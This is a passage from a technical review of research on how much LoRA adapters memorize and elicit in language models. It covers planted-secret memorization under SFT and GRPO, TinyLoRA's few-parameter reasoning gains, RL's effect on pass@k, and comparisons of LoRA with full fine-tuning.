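Capacity is how much an adapter can hold when it is trained only to store information. Tan and colleagues also measured how much it stores while learning an ordinary task. They trained the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Here the model sampled eight answers per question, and an answer scored 1 if it began with the correct text and 0 otherwise.

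The task was to read one field, such as a user's ID number, from an invented personnel record. The record was in the prompt, so the model had nothing to memorize. But the researchers also added questions whose answers appeared only as training targets, such as a request for the code of a user whose record was not given. These answers were random two-digit codes (6.6 bits each) in one version and eight-digit identifiers (26.4 bits each) in the other.

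SFT and GRPO both reached 100% on new records, but only the SFT adapters stored any bits of the secrets. They stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones. Repetition helped them store the longer secrets, raising the amount kept from 4.5 bits for a secret that appeared once in the training set to 23.8 bits for one that appeared 16 times.

The adapter can store millions of bits and the secrets total only about 1,000, so the difference between SFT and GRPO comes from how each method uses the correct answer, not from a lack of space. SFT shows the model the correct answer and directly raises that answer's probability. GRPO uses the correct answer only to score the model's own attempts, so if all eight attempts are wrong, they get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. An identifier that appears 16 times has about 90 million possible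 values, but the model gets only 384 attempts at it over three passes through the data.

The model sometimes found a two-digit code by luck, but too rarely for the adapter to learn it. Before training, the model gave the correct code a probability of about 1 in 550, or 9.1 bits. A code that appeared 64 times got 1,536 attempts, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. Training lowered the average codelength only to 8.9 bits, whereas guessing uniformly among all two-digit codes would give 6.6 bits. The adapter may have begun to learn that these questions call for some kind of code, but it stored nothing about which one.

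GRPO did store some information in a second experiment, on adding three-digit numbers. The backbone solved 77% of these problems before training. SFT raised this to 93.5–96% and GRPO to 94%. To measure how much of the gain was specific to the training examples, Tan and colleagues compared the codelengths of 2,000 training answers with those of 2,000 unseen ones, using adapters trained on other sums to correct for differences in difficulty. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57.

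In this task, most sampled answers were correct, so GRPO rewarded each training answer many times. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, but it applies to a complete answer the model has written, so reinforcing that answer can store information about all its digits. GRPO therefore stores examples the backbone can already produce, but not those it almost never produces.

Even the 193 bits are a very small amount, about a tenth of a bit per example, in an adapter that can hold over 4 million bits. Memorised sums can therefore account for hardly any of the improvement in addition. The backbone already had most of the skill, and training made it more reliable.

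The comparison covers one small model and two artificial tasks. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may explain part of the gap in arithmetic. The learning rate can't explain why GRPO failed to learn the secrets, because the model never sampled them. GRPO might learn them if each correct digit earned partial credit, since it could then find an eight-digit number one digit at a time.

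### From stored bits to facts a model can recall

Stored information is useful only if the model can recall it. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested recall on two sets of facts with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, varying the adapter's rank from 2 to 1,024. PhoneBook, which they built for the purpose, pairs invented names with telephone numbers, and an answer counts only if every character is right. CounterFact consists of statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, so the adapter has to override that knowledge as well as store something new.

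Adapters with a higher rank stored more. At any fixed rank, performance stayed steady until the list reached a certain length, then dropped sharply. The drop came at shorter lengths for lower ranks. Adapters on the MLP matrices again did better than those on the attention matrices.

The adapters failed long before they could have run out of space. The longest lists had 20,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 entries. Each telephone number has ten digits, so 1,000 of them contain about 33,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5 million weights, and at 2 bits per weight it should have room for 300 times as much. But training ran for only 1,500 steps of eight examples each, so with 1,000 entries, each number appeared about 12 times. In the random-token test, each sequence appeared about 320 times at the load where Qwen2.5-0.5B stored the most. The drop therefore probably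 shows how much an adapter can learn in a given amount of training, and a developer is likely to reach that limit before running out of space.

Back and colleagues divided the length of the longest list an adapter could recall by its number of weights, and found that this ratio peaked at a low rank, around 4. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored more bits per weight at rank 16 than at rank 1. The limit on list length may also explain this apparent contradiction. Back and colleagues' lists stopped at 20,000 tokens, which would understate the capacity per weight of a high-rank adapter that could have recalled a longer list.

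Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked for a formula that predicts how well an adapter memorises a text. They trained LoRA modules of many ranks on texts of many lengths, including real documents, random tokens and telephone lists, and recorded how far training reduced the average loss per token. The results fit a power law:

ΔL = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here ΔL is the reduction in loss, r is the rank and ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise. C, α and β are positive constants that depend on the model and the data, and b is an offset. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in each setting. Xu and colleagues left out runs in which the loss had fallen to 0.69 or below, so the formula describes only adapters that had not fully memorised the tokens.

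That number marks the point at which recall becomes certain. Models often generate text by choosing the most probable token at each step, and a correct token with a probability above 50% is always the most probable. A probability of 50% corresponds to a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms that the formula uses.

When a model gives the correct token a probability below 50%, it can have stored most of a record and still get it wrong. If the probability is 40% in the random-token test, the model has stored 9.7 of the token's 11 bits, but it will output a different token that has a probability of 45%. That error then changes the context for everything that follows. Xu and colleagues saw cases where the average loss was close to zero but almost no tokens were correct, because a few low-probability tokens led to errors in the rest. A smooth formula for the loss is therefore compatible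 with the sudden drops that Back and colleagues observed. As a list grows, the adapter gives the correct digits slightly lower probabilities, and at some length many of them fall below the threshold at about the same time.

Xu and colleagues used this threshold to improve training, concentrating on tokens that the model did not yet predict with a probability above 50%. At rank 64, this raised the share of telephone numbers that Llama-3.1-8B recalled from 59.3% to 100% with no additional weights, so the ordinary adapter evidently had enough capacity for all of them.

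The form of the training data also matters. For the PaperQA test, Back and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on the introductions of 15 recent machine learning papers and asked 450 questions about them. GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 0 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.19 after training on the original text and 5.89 after training on 40 questions and answers about each text. Qwen3-8B scored 4.59 and 5.41 respectively.

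Some of this gain may be elicitation, since the adapter was trained on the same kind of task as the test. But format can't explain all of it, because the models learned more from questions written by GPT-4.1 than from questions in the same format that they had generated themselves. Adding the original text, summaries and rewritten versions raised Llama's score further, to 6.82. An adapter seems to learn a fact better when the training data states it in several forms, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which repeated each fact in different sentences.

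### New facts and damage to old ones

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, studied how training an adapter on new facts affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one with ten different prompts. The model never gave the right answer to 14,373 of the questions. The researchers then trained rank-1 adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of these unknown facts.

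After ten passes, the model answered practically all of the questions correctly when trained on 500 new facts, and 98% when trained on 3,000. A rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices has about 1.8 million weights, so a very small module can add thousands of facts that the pretrained model could not produce. When the researchers mixed in ten familiar facts for every new one, the share of correct answers with 3,000 new facts fell to 48%, apparently because the model learned more slowly.

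After training on 3,000 new facts, the model did worse on other questions. Its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 57.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 38.2% to 29.4% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The original model had declined to answer about 15% of the DBpedia questions, but most of the adapted models answered nearly all of them, whether or not their answers were correct.

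Training on fewer facts sometimes did more damage. Training on only ten lowered MMLU accuracy to 61.5%, while training on a hundred left it at 66.3%. With ten facts, the model produced less than half as many different answers as before, and named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. Training on so few facts apparently also taught the model to overuse a few answers.

Training on the same ten facts moved 111 questions from never right to always right, and the adapter had not been trained on at least 101 of them. In about a fifth of the 111 cases, the original model had refused to answer and the adapted model gave the right answer. So an experiment designed to teach new facts also elicited some that the model already had. Another 409 questions went from always right to never right. Detaching the adapter brings the old answers back, so none of that knowledge is permanently lost.

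### From recall to reasoning

A model that can recite a fact may still be unable to use it. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30. At rank 16, ordinary training produced a model that answered correctly for every pair of numbers it had seen, but for only 41% of new pairs. The adapter had learned part of the rule and memorized the remaining answers individually, even though the rule is far shorter than the list of answers. Concentrating training on weakly predicted tokens raised accuracy on new pairs to 54%.

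Longer texts show a similar gap. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each article in QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension. Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0% of the questions correctly on its own, 42.4% with the adapter and 70.2% with the article in its prompt. The model could clearly read well enough to answer most of the questions, but the adapter did not supply the article's content in a form the model could fully use.

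*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the same two methods on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Using only adapters trained on the relevant passages worked less well than putting the passages in the prompt, because the adapters had lost details needed to answer the questions. Combining the two methods helped. The experiment also included a control adapter trained on general question answering, to separate the effect of storing the passages from the effect of practice at the task.

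Part of the trouble may be how a model combines its sources. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, studied a system in which a second network reads a text and generates a LoRA module for it in one step, without separate training. When the prompt, the module and the backbone gave conflicting answers, the model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the module in 27% and the backbone in 9%. The model also could not reliably combine a chain of three compatible facts split among these sources, and the main failures were in connecting the module's fact to the other two. A module generated this way may be weaker than one trained on its facts, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary adapters.

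Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Position*. They showed that, in a one-layer Transformer, a low-rank update that changes a fact responds to the pattern of activity produced by asking for that fact directly. A question that reaches the fact through another fact produces a different pattern, which the update only partly matches. In their experiments on full-sized models, one adapter stored who was married to whom and another stored where people lived, but together they answered fewer than 10% of questions about where a person's spouse lived. An adapter for tax advice could similarly give this year's rates when asked for them but fail to apply them in a calculation that doesn't mention them.

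## How few trained parameters bring out a skill

An adapter too small to store a skill can still raise a model's score, in which case most of the skill must already have been in the backbone. Researchers have applied this reasoning by training fewer and fewer parameters, in one case a single parameter. Their results are the strongest evidence that adapters elicit existing skills, though the most detailed results come from mathematics and from models that were already good at it.

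### Training parameters chosen at random

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Donoway and colleagues trained a few randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. They measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning raises a score from 40% to 80%, an update that reaches 60% recovers half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds, because choosing the parameters more carefully might reduce the number needed.

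An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters grows. The figures make sense on such a curve only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, because otherwise the curve would start close to 50% with no trained parameters. If 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, the curve gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The same relationship held across task formats, domains, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

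Donoway and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. The parameters work like a library's shelf mark, which can identify one book among a million but is far too short to contain the book's text. A capability the model lacks should need many more parameters, so the number needed may help to distinguish eliciting from teaching.

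The evidence of elicitation is stronger for the first half of the gap than for the rest. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits, or about as much as 70 random telephone numbers. Ten thousand take up 160,000 bits, or nearly 7,000 numbers, which leaves room for some real learning. Also, if the training data contain little that is new to the model, full fine-tuning mostly elicits what the model already has, so recovering 95% of its gain is not evidence about unfamiliar domains.

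### How TinyLoRA works

Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on Llama3-8B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant called TinyLoRA that can train as few as one.

TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix W, which expresses W as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, multiplies that strength by a number called a singular value, and produces one output pattern at the resulting strength. TinyLoRA keeps the r parts with the largest singular values. Their input patterns form the columns of a matrix V, their output patterns form the columns of a matrix U, and a matrix Σ holds their singular values. These three matrices stay fixed during training.

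An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small matrix R, with r rows and r columns, that mixes the patterns:

W + UΣRVᵀ

TinyLoRA trains even less by building R from random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, which also stay fixed:

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training changes only the u numbers in the vector v. Several matrices can share a vector, and if all of them share one, the whole adapter has u parameters. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 in total. The 13-parameter version apparently uses one number for each group of up to 16 matrices.

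Morris and colleagues found that r = 2 worked best. At this setting, the update reduces an input of several thousand numbers to two, mixes them, and turns the result into a correction made of two output patterns. The two input patterns and two output patterns all come from W, so the adapter can change how the backbone combines its own strongest patterns but can't add a new one. Ordinary LoRA is less constrained, and Hu and colleagues found that in GPT-3 it mostly reinforced less prominent directions.

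### Thirteen parameters on GSM8K

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO with four sampled answers per problem and rewarded only exact matches with the correct answer. Training a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points from 76%, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, which leaves even less room for a method of solving word problems than the 545-byte program for Olmo3-32B did. A measure such as task complexity would also count the code that generates the random matrices, but that code contains nothing about mathematics.

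Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did much worse at the same sizes, scoring 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT requires the adapter to absorb more. A written solution contains choices of wording and layout that don't affect the answer, and SFT raises the probability of every token, whether or not it matters. In GRPO, only the rewards carry useful information. Irrelevant details vary between samples and tend to cancel out, while whatever leads to correct answers is reinforced repeatedly. This explanation fits the earlier finding that GRPO adapters stored none of the planted secrets.

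However, the comparison changes the source of the training data as well as the training method, because GRPO trained on the model's own answers and SFT on solutions from another source. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently, so RL's advantage at this size may not come from the reward alone.

### Two starting scores

The size of the gain depends on the model's score before adapter training, and Morris and colleagues report two different scores for GSM8K. In the text, the score is 76%. In a table of results on several mathematics tests, it is 88.2%, rising to 91.8% with the 13-parameter adapter. The gain in the table is therefore less than 4 points instead of 15.

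The table's caption credits the scores for untrained and fully trained models to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists identical scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning. The table therefore seems to compare adapters on the instruction-tuned model with the base model's scores before and after full training.

This explains the 88.2% but not the 76%, and Morris and colleagues do not describe how they measured the 76%. An instruction-tuned model would not normally score 12 points lower than its base model on school mathematics. The test may have marked many correct answers wrong because of their format. If so, part of the 15-point gain would come from learning the answer format, which would still be elicitation but weaker evidence about reasoning.

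### Harder mathematics and larger models

In a further experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on about 8,500 difficult problems and tested the models on GSM8K and five harder sets, including AIME24, which contains the 30 problems from a demanding American school competition in 2024. The table below gives average scores over all six sets. Where it lists two parameter counts, the smaller is for the 7B models and the larger for the 3B model.

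| Model | No training | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 196 parameters appear to recover 87% of the improvement from full training, but this calculation uses the base model's scores. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, don't have this problem. With that model, 196 parameters recovered 29% of the improvement and 392 recovered 70%. On AIME24, the 392-parameter adapter scored 26.7% and full training scored 40.0%, a difference of four problems. A few hundred parameters can thus bring out a large part of what RL achieves on hard problems, but the rest may need finer adjustments or new learning.

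Across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the fully trained model's performance. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. If the adapter had to contain the skill, there would be no obvious reason for a larger model to need a smaller adapter.

Part of this trend may come from the choice of threshold. The threshold is 95% of the final score rather than of the improvement, and larger models start closer to their final score. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B already scores 92.9% on GSM8K, 97% of its score after full training, so a model like this would pass the threshold without an adapter.

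### Small models and 29 reasoning traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides better evidence on model size. It uses supervised fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This recovered substantial reasoning performance in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions improved only slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting unseen traces.

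All three models were trained on the same 29 traces, but the two smaller ones learned to imitate the text without becoming reliably better at solving problems. If the traces had supplied the skill, the smaller models should have gained something from them too. The large model presumably already had most of the needed skill and learned from the traces to use it in long solutions.

A rank-1 LoRA module also worked on the 32B model. It trained 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so the gain did not depend on the large model having more parameters to train. But 0.03% of 32 billion is still about 10 million parameters, nearly a million times as many as in the smallest successful TinyLoRA adapter. The tiny amount of training data is therefore stronger evidence of elicitation here than the size of the module.

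In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti used RL to train small models of up to 1.5 billion weights for less than a day on one GPU. Rank-8 LoRA modules consistently failed to improve the models' reasoning. Rank-256 modules raised the scores of general instruction-tuned models, but the performance of some highly specialised models collapsed. Rank-8 modules have far more parameters than TinyLoRA, so their size probably doesn't fully explain why they failed. Small pretrained models may have less to elicit, or the training may have been too short.

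### What the starting models had already learned

The 13-parameter adapter changed a model that had already been instruction-tuned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training shortens the programs needed to reach a given score, so before TinyLoRA began, instruction tuning had already done some of what a larger adapter might have done on a plain pretrained model. Qwen's base models are unusual even without post-training. Zeng and colleagues report that the models can follow instructions and check their own work before any RL, and attribute this to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 88.2% without further training, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.7% and Mistral-7B 21.2%.

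Another worry is that the pretraining data included test problems or close copies of them (contamination). Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed only about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama 3.2 3B reached 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining, although differences in architecture could also play a part.

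Even with contamination, the adapter would be eliciting something already in the backbone. But if Qwen had memorized solutions to problems like those in the test, a tiny adapter could raise its score by making it recall them more reliably, and the result would be weak evidence of general mathematical skill. Llama needs more trained parameters, which suggests that the figure of 13 is specific to one model family and a type of problem it handles well. Morris and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend from mathematics to fields such as science or creative writing.

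### Style and the choice of words

Morris and colleagues theorize that so few parameters can be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs and have to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO. RL had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

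The trained model almost always began its answers with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with the same word. This alone raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain from RL. They then generated answers using the base model's tokens, except where the trained model's top choice differed from the base model's, in which case they used the trained model's token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The answers also became almost twice as long.

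Simple differences in style therefore explain some, but not most, of the improvement. Automatically inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model often used when checking its work, did not reproduce the effect of the later replacements. Using the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed also failed to reproduce it, bringing the score to only 14.7%. The improvement depended on the trained model's specific choices at particular points.

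The trained model had to run at every step to supply those choices, so the experiment shows where the gain arises but not that the base model could have found the right tokens by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours answers with a high overall probability under the base model. It added 2.4 to 3.5 points on an easier test but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Favouring the base model's high-probability answers therefore did not replace RL, at least with this method and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

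### Whether RL extends a model's reach

If RL can build new reasoning ability, then a successful RL-trained adapter might hold some of it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring how many it can solve at all.

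In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before RL and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23.

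A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to solutions written by the RL model, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation (here, SFT on reasoning traces from a stronger model) did raise performance at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation, unlike current RL, can add new reasoning patterns.

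Their own figures support a weaker claim than "RL never extends a model's reach". On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six RL algorithms they compared ended slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Longer training with GRPO reduced the 256-attempt score to 95.4%. These differences are small beside the rise at one attempt, from 34.5% to over 73%. RL clearly made these models more reliable, but it changed their reach little in either direction.

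Zeng and colleagues got quite different results with Mistral-Small-24B. After RL, it stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base version on AIME24 and another competition, even at 128 attempts. Before RL, it almost never checked its work or went back to try another approach, and afterwards it did so in about half of its answers. The 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models already did this before RL and changed little. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models, so their finding may partly reflect how much of this behaviour Qwen had learned in pretraining. The base version of Mistral might still catch up after thousands of attempts, but it could not reach these solutions within any ordinary number of attempts.

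Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, agree with Yue and colleagues about ordinary RL, which lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They trace this to problems on which every sampled answer fails, the same obstacle that kept GRPO from learning the planted secrets. To get past it, they find problems that the model can barely solve, or just fails to solve, in 256 attempts, train it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then return to RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models.

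Cai and colleagues think this expands what the models can do, but it isn't clear how much the teacher taught them. The solutions covered only about 60 problems, and the experiment with 29 traces suggests that a set this small can also elicit a skill the model already has. A model that fails 256 times may still have the skill. The result shows that a few examples can give RL a starting point where random sampling finds none.

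RL may add more in tasks with many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares RL and SFT on a 7B model that answers questions with a search tool. When each search depended on the result of the previous one, RL increased the range of questions the model could answer, while SFT on matched data reduced it. RL did not bring this gain on pure reasoning problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides of the dispute, similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how close the model already is to solving the task.

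The agent study attributes the wider range to strategies that the base model already used occasionally. For example, if a task needs four correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts and has a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If RL on easier tasks raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds in about two attempts out of three. The rise in pass@256 would look like a new ability, even though the model could already take each step.

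## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on new domains

Eliciting a skill the pretrained model already has takes few bits, so even a small adapter should do as well as full fine-tuning if it only has to elicit. If the training data contain a lot that is new to the model, a small adapter should fall behind, and the gap should widen as the data grow. Researchers can look for this pattern by training the same model on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

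A single comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning can mislead. A tie does not prove that the adapter only elicited knowledge already in the pretrained model, because an adapter with enough capacity can also match full fine-tuning on entirely new material, such as the telephone list. If LoRA scores lower, the cause may be a poor learning rate (the size of each training step) rather than too little capacity. Results over a range of ranks and amounts of data are therefore better evidence than one pair of scores.

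### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on LLaMA2-7B. For continued pretraining (further training on raw text), they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used question-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They applied LoRA to all the attention and MLP matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

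The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on 20 billion tokens of raw text or four passes through the questions. The code scores are from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the mathematics scores are from GSM8K.

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
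| Programming questions and answers | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

On raw text, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. After 250 million tokens of code, all four models scored between 14% and 15%. After 20 billion, the rank-256 LoRA model scored only about as high as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. On the mathematical web pages, the rank-16 model did not improve between 250 million and 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning raised the score from 15.5% to 29.3%.

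In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched the best result of full fine-tuning, which was 49.7% after eight passes. Rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning in mathematics but not in code. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer to the model's pretraining data than programming problems are.

The two mathematics rows also show how much the form of the data matters. A rank-16 module scored 58.0% after training on the questions and 15.8% after training on far more raw text. GPT-3.5 created the questions by rewriting and extending problems from two training sets, including GSM8K's, so the module was trained on the kind of problem in the test. Much of the arithmetic and reading ability probably came from the backbone, though the module may also have learned some methods from the worked solutions.

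Full fine-tuning usually damaged other abilities more than LoRA did. Biderman and colleagues measured this forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA. After 16 passes through the programming questions, it was 41.4% with full fine-tuning, 51.0% with rank-64 LoRA and 60.9% with rank-16 LoRA. When the training data was mathematics, rank-256 LoRA caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

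To see why LoRA fell behind on code, Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones. In one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, reproducing 90% of the variation in this difference required a rank of more than 1,500. Even after 250 million tokens, the rank of the difference was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA module. But this does not prove that the task requires such a high rank. As Biderman and colleagues acknowledge, full fine-tuning may not find a low-rank solution even where one exists. They also show that adding slight random noise to a matrix produces a similarly high-rank difference.

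### When LoRA keeps up

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* described conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. John Schulman and others at the company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, a collection of instructions and responses, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning examples. They varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate each time and measured the loss.

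High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same loss curve, which fell steadily as the number of training steps multiplied. Lower-rank modules followed this curve at first, but then their loss began to fall more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. This pattern is expected if an adapter is running out of capacity.

LoRA's results depended heavily on the learning rate and on which matrices the modules covered. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts LoRA at a disadvantage. LoRA also needed modules on the MLP matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 module on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 module on the MLP matrices, although each had about 250 million weights. Adding attention modules to the MLP modules brought no benefit. At every rank, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

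In reinforcement learning (RL), even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for their main tests because Qwen's mathematical pretraining makes it harder to tell what RL adds. If each reward provides one bit, about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 module on this model has 3 million weights.

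A rank-1 LoRA could store these bits whether RL taught the model something new or elicited what it already had, so the tie with full fine-tuning doesn't show which happened. The estimate is more informative. If it is right, the rewards supplied no more outside information than about 14,000 random telephone numbers contain, and the model produced the text of the solutions.

### How far the two studies agree

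Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA does worse on very large datasets of the kind used in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA roughly equal to full fine-tuning on Tülu-v2-mix, a general instruction dataset with about 326,000 examples. Both groups found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that modules on the attention matrices alone do worse than modules on the MLP matrices.

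A rough count of bits explains most of the remaining difference. At the 2 bits per weight from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, a module on LLaMA2-7B can hold 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.3 billion at rank 256. Schulman and colleagues estimate that typical training text contains around one bit per token. Twenty billion tokens would then far exceed the capacity of every module that Biderman and colleagues tried, and would also be well past Donoway and colleagues' threshold for teaching. The instruction datasets would fit easily in a rank-256 module.

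A rank-64 module should have had four times the capacity it needed for the programming questions, yet it scored 5 points below full fine-tuning after the same number of passes, so capacity alone does not explain the gap. LoRA may learn more slowly from such data even when it has capacity left. The measurements differ too, since Biderman and colleagues ran the programs the models wrote, while Thinking Machines Lab compared losses. Llama 3 is also newer than LLaMA2 and may have had less to learn.

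### Reproductions and a counterexample

Other groups have confirmed the main results on a smaller scale. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's training software, reports that a rank-1 module on SmolLM3-3B matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps of RL on mathematics. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B in both supervised fine-tuning and RL with little data. In *SRPO* (2026), which has a model reflect on its failed attempts and learn from the result, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME24.

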